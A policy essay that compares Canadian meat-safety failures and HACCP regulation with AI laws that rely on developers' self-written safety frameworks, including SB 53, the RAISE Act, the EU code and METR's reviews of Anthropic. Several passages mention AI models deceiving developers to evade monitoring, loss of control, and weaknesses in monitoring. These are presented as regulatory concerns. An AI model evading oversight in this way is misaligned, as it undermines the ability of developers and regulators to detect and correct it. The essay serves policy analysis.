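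They were following the advice of Health Canada, the department that sets food safety standards. Under its *Listeria* policy, a company that found the bacteria on its equipment had to clean the area and retest, and could carry on if the result was negative. The policy mentioned trend analysis but did not explain it. Maple Leaf's own policy required such analysis, but nobody did it.

If each cleaning had removed all the bacteria, and new contamination had reached a given line about twice a year, the chance of four or more positive results on that line within ten weeks would have been about 1 in 1,500, by a rough calculation. A positive every two or three weeks was therefore strong evidence that the bacteria had survived the cleaning. The company's expert panel later concluded that the bacteria had probably been living in meat residue deep inside the slicing machines. Maple Leaf said it would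 have had to close the plant for three days to take the slicers apart and clean them, though Weatherill also heard that the job could take much less time.

Staff reported the positive results to head office but not to the government's inspectors. No rule required staff to share the results or inspectors to ask for them. According to Manitoba Co-operator's *Listeria Warning Signs Missed*, the plant kept the results in a book that inspectors could easily consult. Brian Evans, CFIA's executive vice-president, said the plant had not provided the information to the inspector. Both accounts can be true, because Weatherill found that the inspectors never specifically asked for it.

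The *Listeria* tests at Bartor Road were in the HACCP plan, unlike many of the company tests that American inspectors had overlooked, but inspectors still did not see the results. Inspectors at Boar's Head did see and record the warning signs, but nobody closed the plant.

In April 2008, while the positive results were accumulating, CFIA introduced a new inspection method called the Compliance Verification System. It gave inspectors a list of daily, monthly and annual tasks and required a full audit of each plant's key controls every two years. The previous rules had required an audit every three months, but Bartor Road had received only three of the 12 it was due between 2005 and 2007. For fish plants, CFIA required a full review every six months, because research showed that standards tended to slip when the gap reached eight months.

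None of the inspectors' new tasks clearly included checking a company's *Listeria* testing, although CFIA's manual required plants to control such bacteria. In 2005 the agency had also stopped requiring its inspectors to test surfaces that touch food, partly to match American rules. That left the company's tests as the main source of information about *Listeria* on its machines.

Weatherill nevertheless called HACCP a sound approach and reported broad support for the new inspection system. She mainly criticized how CFIA had introduced it. The agency had tried the system at about 120 plants, including Bartor Road, but managers went ahead without working out in detail how many staff it would need. They had an evaluation of the trial, but Weatherill heard that it had not been discussed at every level of the agency. CFIA also developed training for the system but did not deliver all of it.

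Maple Leaf increased the danger by selling large packs of low-salt meat to hospitals and care homes, where many people are vulnerable to *Listeria*. Low-salt meat suits many patients, but *Listeria* grows more easily in it. Weatherill heard that demand had risen from 20 cases a week to between 2,000 and 3,000. The company did not adapt its safety procedures to the new recipe or customers, and it did not hold meat until test results came back. A hazard analysis that considered who would eat the product could have identified the risk before any test came back positive.

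Michael McCain, Maple Leaf's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that the problem was more a failure to analyse the company's findings than a failure of inspection. He also said the company had not been obliged to collect the data. The regulations did not require it to, but the plant's own HACCP plan required the tests.

### XL Foods, 2012

Four years later, *E. coli* O157:H7 in beef from the XL Foods plant in Brooks, Alberta, made 18 people ill and led to the largest meat recall in Canadian history. Reuters' *Lax safety enforcement caused Canada beef contamination* (2013) put the recall at 4,000 tonnes. According to Meat+Poultry, the recall covered more than 1,800 products and cost the industry an estimated $16 million to $27 million.

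The table follows CFIA's *Timeline of Events*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 24, 27, 28 and 29 and September 5, 2012 | XL produces the beef that it later recalls |
| September 4 | CFIA finds the bacterium in trimmings at a company that XL supplies, and FSIS reports a positive test on XL beef |
| September 6 | CFIA asks XL orally for test results and distribution records |
| September 7 | CFIA repeats the request in writing, with a deadline of September 8 |
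| September 10–11 | XL supplies the information in batches |
| September 16 | CFIA and XL begin warning the public |
| September 21 | CFIA adds August 27 and 29 to the dates under recall |
| September 27 | CFIA suspends the plant's licence |
| October 23 | The plant reopens under extra supervision |

XL missed the deadline by two to three days, but that explains only part of the 12 days between the first positive tests and the first public warning. CFIA took another five days after receiving the last records. It identified two more risky production days only on September 21, when FSIS called with concerns about the same dates. In CFIA's defence, it had at first found no sign that the affected batches had reached Canadian shops.

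Canada's auditor general later concluded that CFIA investigated promptly but "did not adequately manage the food recall system", according to The Western Producer's *Auditor finds CFIA response inadequate* (2013). Global News said his team found widespread confusion among officials during emergencies, and that XL had received multiple calls from CFIA officials. Some of the delay in getting the records may therefore have been the government's fault.

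CFIA used XL's own information to identify the risky production days, so the company could have looked for the pattern first. The agency's technical team found that XL had not been properly analysing trends in its test results. Staff had also sometimes broken the rules for taking samples, which could have made some results inaccurate.

The team also found that XL did not always practise "bracketing", which means diverting the containers filled just before and just after one that tests positive. A test covers only a small amount of meat, and the neighbouring containers may hold beef from the same contaminated carcass. XL dealt properly with the containers that tested positive, but some of their neighbours could still be sold as fresh meat. These lapses made the recall much larger. According to Country Guide's *XL beef recall revealed 'weak safety culture'*, all products from the contaminated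 dates had to be included because XL could not show that the problem was limited to a few containers.

An independent panel appointed by the government concluded in June 2013 that the contaminated beef would not have left the plant if XL had analysed its data properly, responded to the unusually high number of positive test results in late August and followed its own procedures. Food Safety News' *Weak Food Safety Culture Led to XL Foods Recall, Review Finds* reported that the company had never practised a recall on a realistic scale.

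The panel also blamed a lax attitude among government staff. According to Food in Canada, its recommendations included requiring companies to analyse their data as often as their own plans specified and to notify CFIA immediately when positives rose sharply. Weatherill had made similar recommendations about *Listeria* in 2009.

### Inspector numbers and inspectors' instructions

After the 2008 outbreak, the federal inspectors' union argued that CFIA had too few inspectors. Weatherill's findings partly support this. The day-shift inspector at Bartor Road was responsible for seven plants, including cold stores. Visiting all seven in an eight-hour day would have left little more than an hour for each, including travel. The plant cleaned its production lines between midnight and the morning shift, when no inspector was scheduled.

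But Weatherill heard conflicting accounts of staffing and could not establish how many inspectors the new system had or needed. She recommended that CFIA hire outside experts to find out. CFIA later received extra money for its *Listeria* work and to have inspectors present every day on plants' shifts, according to CFIA's evaluation of its meat programmes.

More inspectors with the same list of tasks might still have missed the results, because none of those tasks required them to look at the results. Weatherill also heard that some inspectors lacked curiosity, and that CFIA had not expressly encouraged them to use their own judgement. Some said they had no time for anything beyond the required tasks, while others liked that they only had to follow instructions. More time would have helped the first group, but probably not the second.

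A shortage of inspectors explains XL less convincingly, because CFIA had 46 staff assigned there full-time. But many of them were probably examining carcasses, so the total does not show whether enough people were checking the company's controls.

The union representing XL's workers questioned the inspectors' competence instead. CFIA (2012) replied that its inspectors were professional and diligent. The union had an interest in blaming the government, since XL had laid off workers while its licence was suspended, but the panel's finding that government staff were lax gives some support to the union's criticism.

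Neither inquiry can show how common these failures were, because investigators chose the plants after people had fallen ill. Weatherill noted that more than 400 Canadian meat companies operated every day without incident. But contamination rarely causes a recognised outbreak, so some of them may also have had repeated positive tests that nobody compared. Canada had about 235 food recalls a year at the time, but only five or six outbreaks from contaminated food that had reached consumers. CFIA could have learned more about how common the problem was by reading the *Listeria* results at a random sample of plants.

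### Choosing which plants to inspect

Bartor Road's good record was one reason people thought it needed little oversight. CFIA now makes this kind of judgement partly with a risk model, which helps it decide how often to inspect food plants. The model's data include information that companies supply about their products and controls.

In 2024, *Listeria* in refrigerated plant-based milk from a factory in Pickering, Ontario, infected 20 people, three of whom died. According to press reports, the model had not identified the factory as a priority for inspection.

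At Bartor Road, the company's silence limited what inspectors learned about a plant they were already visiting. When a risk model relies on company information, that information can also affect whether inspectors visit at all. If a company understates its risks, the error may last for years, because the model makes inspectors less likely to visit and discover it.

One outbreak at a low-priority plant does not prove that the model is bad. Suppose a country has 9,000 low-risk plants, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outbreak in a given year, and 1,000 high-risk plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Even if the model ranked every plant correctly, the low-risk plants would cause about 47 percent of the outbreaks. CFIA could test the model better by inspecting some low-priority plants at random and comparing what it finds with what the companies reported.

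## How AI laws use safety frameworks written by developers

CFIA's risk model depends on information from the companies it ranks, and the first laws on the most advanced AI systems also depend heavily on what developers tell the government. California, New York and the European Union all expect the largest developers to write their own safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on this approach.

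| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who approves it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, but the AI Office receives it |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | The same | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risks |
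| Who may inspect | No inspection programme | No inspection programme, but a new office can make rules | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can the developer rewrite it? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, if it sends the new version to the AI Office |

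### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters.

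The act lists the subjects a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models the company uses only internally. The risks covered are catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But the act does not set the thresholds or prescribe any safeguard. A developer has to explain its approach, and no official decides whether it is good enough.

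The framework has legal force because a provision penalises large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that promises less has less to comply with. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has filters that block such requests. Releasing the model without the filters would break the law, even though nothing in the law itself refers to filters.

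When developers release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the full text for five years. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which BillTrack50 puts at up to $1 million. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties.

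Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, which SB 53 does not require. The law does protect employees who report serious dangers. Since the state has no inspectors in these companies, employees may be its best chance of learning about something a developer has left out.

### New York's RAISE Act

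New York's law started out stricter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a version that required an annual independent audit and let state officials see the developer's unredacted safety protocol. But Governor Kathy Hochul had made her approval conditional on amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that, after the amendments, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Instead of undergoing a compulsory audit, a large developer must state how far third-party evaluators were involved in its assessments, and a company that used none could say so and still comply.

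New York did keep a specialised regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the act and can make rules. The office shares enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to Davis Polk. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that it may want a similar leading role in AI. The office's rules will partly determine how demanding the law becomes. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life.

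Both laws define such incidents narrowly. Under the definition quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into a stranger's computer without hurting anyone, the incident might therefore not qualify. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm but left out deception.

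### The EU's code and the AI Office

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission by other means that it complies with the act.

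Each signatory writes its own framework, as companies do under the American state laws, but the code is more specific about what the framework must contain. Every signatory has to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It has to say in advance what level of risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

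The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the framework within five business days of its completion and normally a detailed report before each model goes on the market. The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks and can leave out commercially sensitive information.

The AI Office does not approve frameworks, but it can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and require access to the source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3 percent is €1.5 billion, which is enough to affect its decisions, while California's $1 million probably is not. Because the fine is for breaching the AI Act, a company's departure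 from its own framework matters mainly as evidence that it has not managed the risk.

### Changing the promise

SB 53 provides for revisions to safety frameworks and requires developers to review them at least once a year, but it does not stop developers from weakening their commitments. The company in the earlier example could replace its promise of filters with a promise of monitoring on June 1, release the model on June 2, and publish the new framework by July 1. The report due at release might reveal the change sooner, but nobody in government could reject the company's reasons for it.

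There are good reasons to let developers change their frameworks, since an update can make a threshold more accurate as well as more lenient. Developers wrote their first thresholds before they knew much about how dangerous abilities would develop, and a fixed document could commit them to useless tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report.

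Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, has accused Anthropic of using this freedom to commit itself to less. Encode has a stake in how SB 53 works, since the California Legislature lists it as a sponsor of the bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also said Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with nothing binding on models used inside the company.

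Calvin's second criticism matters more for the law. If a company has one document for the public and another for the regulator, the state can enforce only the second. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also said the company had supported SB 53 when that was politically risky and had argued for a stronger version. A company may want a strict law and still prefer not to risk penalties over its more ambitious promises.

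An early dispute over SB 53 concerned how to interpret a developer's framework. In February 2026 *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model high-risk in cybersecurity, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said this model could not do so and that it was confident it had complied.

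A court would have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite to settle that allegation. California does not appear to have announced a penalty over this or any other framework, and the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer since its powers began. New York cannot enforce its act until January. It is too early to conclude much from the absence of penalties, particularly in Europe.

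### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside checks on a developer's claims have so far been voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

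The next review reached a similar result on a different risk, that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the models of July 2026 posed little risk, but they thought this was mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

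The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the published report could not have learned this. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing.

METR had much more access to the company in its third piece of work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, or about half a year of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could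 refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to test the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark scores behind this estimate had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused around 80 percent of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was.

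The factor of two matters because Anthropic had used it in its August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

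The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but hid how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and the overall pace of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

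### Evidence only the evaluators saw

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted information, but readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

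On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs the company's UK and Ireland business, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

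The reason for secrecy is plausible, since a method that speeds up AI research would be valuable to a competitor and publishing it could accelerate the AI race. It is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential. SB 53 entitles California only to summaries of the developer's own assessments of internal use. The AI Office could demand more, but its powers cover models on the EU market, and some of the material METR examined was about models that Anthropic had not released.

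Anthropic had already begun to widen outside access when METR published its findings in November. Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese report on the arrangement (2026) describes an October 15 announcement that six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. These terms are a real improvement on those of the October review, which began under the older arrangement. But Anthropic offered the access voluntarily, and none of the three laws requires other developers to do the same.

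### The bills before Congress

The main federal proposals would do more than have developers publish frameworks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Amodei published his own outline at the end of November.

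| Proposal | Evaluators inside companies | Approval or power to block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No; independent organisations would check models | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | No; independent organisations would check models | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Yes, government evaluators | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
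| Amodei's outline | Yes | Government could block risky training |

Of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act is closest to the existing state laws because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the original version in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, which praised that version, said it would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Lori Trahan's revised bill, like the other two bills, would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally backed it.

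Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would amount to a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would take the most control away from developers. Government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. This would cover the internal models that Calvin said Anthropic's compliance framework left without binding rules. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Most of these powers would not take effect for 18 months.

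Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This is stricter than anything in SB 53. But Mowshowitz had argued that an earlier draft bill, which leaked from Anthropic, was not clearly better than no federal law because it would have overridden so much state law.

Without waiting for Congress to act, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

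## How far the food inspection record applies to AI frameworks

Writers on AI often cite meat inspection, but usually the scandal of 1906 rather than the HACCP rule of 1996. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* uses *The Jungle* as a warning about AI companies that judge their own products. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, compares the food laws of 1906 with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed before he signed SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model's risks before release, but would not have required an official to find it safe. Lindsey also warns that companies can shape the laws that govern them. The largest meatpackers came to accept federal inspection on the condition that taxpayers paid for it, and the law then burdened their smaller competitors more.

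These are good arguments for having an independent regulator. They are less useful for deciding what the regulator should do once companies write the safety plans, because the history ends 90 years before HACCP.

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written before SB 53, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with the food, nuclear, drug and aviation industries. They found that governments define acceptable risk in those industries and companies must prove that they stay within it. American nuclear operators, for example, must keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. AI developers set their own limits, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of good practice. Meat fits this contrast less well than nuclear power does, because a meat company chooses many of its own critical limits and FSIS cannot close a plant just for failing the *Salmonella* standard.

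Others treat food safety as a model to copy. Hubert, in *Cybersecurity Is Like Food Safety*, proposed a "digital HACCP" because security depends more on what people do every day than on what they buy. Coglianese and Crum (2025), a law professor and a computer scientist, make the closest comparison with AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They want the law to require AI companies to write and follow their own risk plans, and they cite HACCP as a precedent.

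### The theory of management-based regulation

Coglianese had worked out the theory two decades earlier with Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They distinguished three kinds of rule. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a type of chiller; limit results, such as the share of birds with *Salmonella*; or require companies to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them, which is management-based regulation. They thought the third kind worked best where the government cannot easily measure results and where companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule to fit.

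AI clearly meets the first condition. Coglianese and Crum argue that it also meets the second, since AI does everything from recommending films to driving cars. Their argument is less convincing for the few companies that safety framework laws cover. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for government approval of frontier models, points out that developers all build these models in much the same way. But this shared technology changes quickly, so a detailed rule could still be out of date within a year.

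Meeting both conditions is not enough, because a company may write a poor plan or ignore a good one. Coglianese and Lazer modelled a company as deciding first whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. It carries out the plan only if *M* > −*P*, where *M* is its net gain from doing so (negative if it loses money) and *P* is the expected penalty for not doing so. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

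Suppose a promised safeguard would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single broken promise saves the company at least $19 million, even if the state is certain to find out. A European developer with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of up to €1.5 billion if the broken promise also breaches the AI Act, so breaking a €20 million promise would lose it money on average if the chance of the full fine were above about 1.3 percent. Lawsuits and damage to reputation add to the penalty in both places. Unlike California, FSIS had a severe penalty, closing a plant, but it seldom imposed it.

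Enforcement can also discourage planning. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company sees a 10 percent chance that a study will save it $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 before its own cost. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then make the company spend $2 million on it, the expected value falls to minus $100,000. The company is then better off not doing the study.

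When HACCP became compulsory, companies that had used it voluntarily cut control points from their plans, often to one per plan. Encode's complaint that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework for the regulator describes the same response to a legal requirement. But auditors in the meat plants found that most companies still used more controls than they listed, so a short legal document does not prove that a company has become less careful.

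Evidence from outside food is mixed. Massachusetts made companies plan to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not make them carry out the plans. About 80 percent of surveyed facilities made at least some of the changes they had identified, and use of the chemicals fell by 41 percent in the 1990s. But toxic emissions also fell faster than average in many other New England states, which had no comparable law. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that the benefits of such strategies were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

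### Reserving a decision for the government

USDA could not leave the final judgement on each carcass to companies, because Congress had given that job to government inspectors and the courts enforced it. AI laws reserve far fewer decisions for government. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but neither the EU nor the two states require government approval before a model is released. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum post, therefore calls SB 53 a pure disclosure regime, which slightly understates the law because California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework.

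The food record also shows the risk of relying on such a clause. The courts protected the requirement that an inspector look at each bird, but that look now lasts less than half a second and cannot reveal the bacteria that cause most of the illness. A law that required an official to approve each AI model could likewise produce approvals that do little to establish whether the model is safe. The law would be more useful if it specified what evidence the official must see and let the official refuse approval when that evidence is inadequate, but did not prescribe a testing method that may soon be obsolete.

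### A measured result with legal force

*Salmonella* on broilers rose for several years while every plant had a HACCP plan, and fell after the government began using its own tests more. Juice is an even better example of company plans working alongside government controls. Coglianese and Crum argue for flexible rules by citing a finding that HACCP reduced illness, but the finding comes from Minor and Parrett's study of juice, where companies must also meet a fixed target for removing germs. Such a target is closer to what Coglianese and Crum call a guardrail than to a leash. They accept that leashes and guardrails can work together, and the juice rule is a reason to think regulators should combine them.

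SB 53 has no equivalent target. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes that a regulator set minimum standards for published frameworks and never lower them.

However, it is unclear what the regulator would measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected to a proposed federal framework because there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even a model's ability to help with weapons. Under the proposal, a federal body would develop these methods later with the companies it was measuring. Setting a number too early could be worse than having none if developers trained their models to pass the test.

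Regulators can use evidence without having one number for the whole risk. Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on fixed limits than on judging each operator's "safety case", a written argument that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonable. An AI regulator could also judge safety cases, and it could set thresholds for narrower things it can measure, such as how often a company's monitoring catches a model that testers have instructed to misbehave. The regulator would have a clear reason to act if a company missed a threshold, although meeting it would not prove the model safe.

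*Supreme Beef* also shows that drafting matters. FSIS had a numerical standard and a penalty for failing it, but lost the penalty because of how the court read "rendered" in the meat act. In the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, the rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the proposal does not define, so companies would have a strong reason to contest its meaning in court.

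### Automatic consequences for violations

FSIS let one plant collect 154 violation records for faeces in a year without suspending it, and auditors repeatedly asked for a rule on how many violations should trigger action. The AI laws have no such rule either. In California, the attorney general decides whether to seek a penalty. Legislators also weakened the bill before it passed. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. They also removed contractors from its whistleblower protections.

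Automatic penalties after a fixed number of violations would work less well for AI than for meat. A large slaughterhouse can break the same rule every day, while a developer may release only a few major models a year and break its framework in a different way each time. Automatic penalties also give people a reason to hide problems. One meat plant moved control points out of its HACCP plan because inspectors were finding too many violations. Similarly, a developer that expected a fine for every bad test result might run fewer tests.

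These objections are stronger against automatic fines than against automatic reviews. A law could require an outside review within, say, 30 days of any confirmed departure from a framework, and leave the penalty to a regulator or judge. FSIS often had the records it needed, but no deadline forced anyone to consider them together.

### People who can judge a plan

Most meat inspectors could tell whether a company was following its HACCP plan but not whether the plan was any good, and FSIS was slow to hire the specialists who could. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts the same difficulty for AI and lists the capacity to review safety cases as one of the main challenges for both developers and regulators.

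California has no inspectors of AI companies, but it would need far fewer than FSIS has. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* counts about five to eight large developers under SB 53. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, so repeating it twice a year at eight companies would take about eight full-time evaluators. This is a minimum, since METR examined one question at one company, but even ten times as many evaluators would be a small agency by USDA's standards.

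Finding suitable people may be harder than paying for the posts. The people best able to judge a frontier developer's safety work often work for one, or could earn much more there than in government. Private auditors can fill some of the gap, and the White House has told developers to hire them by the end of the year. But Coglianese and Lazer warned that auditors whom companies choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, so the government still needs some experts of its own to judge both the auditors and the companies.

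### Testing the system before making it permanent

USDA made company sorting permanent after a pilot that relied on volunteers and began without a control group, so it never learned how much difference the sorting itself made. AI safety frameworks also began with volunteers, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published one. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary adoption is a normal route to good law, since it lets companies show that a practice is workable before governments require it. HACCP took the same route, from voluntary use in the early 1970s to a federal rule in 1996.

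Showing that companies can write frameworks does not show that the frameworks reduce risk. A controlled trial to test whether they do would be nearly impossible, because there are too few developers to compare and the catastrophes are too rare to count. New York's law takes effect a year after California's, but comparing the two states would not help because both laws cover mostly the same companies. Wildeford also gives a reason not to wait. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911, but the worst AI accidents might leave nobody able to learn from them.

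Governments could still test parts of the system. Canada made its poultry sorters find defects on a fast-moving line before it let them work alone. An AI regulator could similarly give a company's safety team, or an outside auditor, a model with a hidden flaw and see whether they find it. It could also pick releases at random for a deeper review and compare what the reviewers find with what the company reported. Both measures would show whether the people checking the models can detect a known problem, without delaying a law.

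### Where AI differs from meat

The government had inspected meat for a century before HACCP, so critics could point to inspectors whose work companies had taken over. The United States had no compulsory inspection of frontier AI models for companies to take over. Government AI safety institutes evaluated some models but, as Behrens and Özcan noted, only if developers chose to give them access. SB 53 did not change that, though it made some voluntary promises enforceable. The charge of delegation is therefore weaker against AI frameworks than against letting meat companies do their own sorting. Seafood is a better comparison, because the government had rarely visited those plants before HACCP either. The problem with seafood HACCP was that inspectors still came only about once a year and then relied on the company's records.

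AI oversight could still weaken. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that Congress might override state AI laws before the federal system replacing them could function. That would temporarily leave less oversight than there is now.

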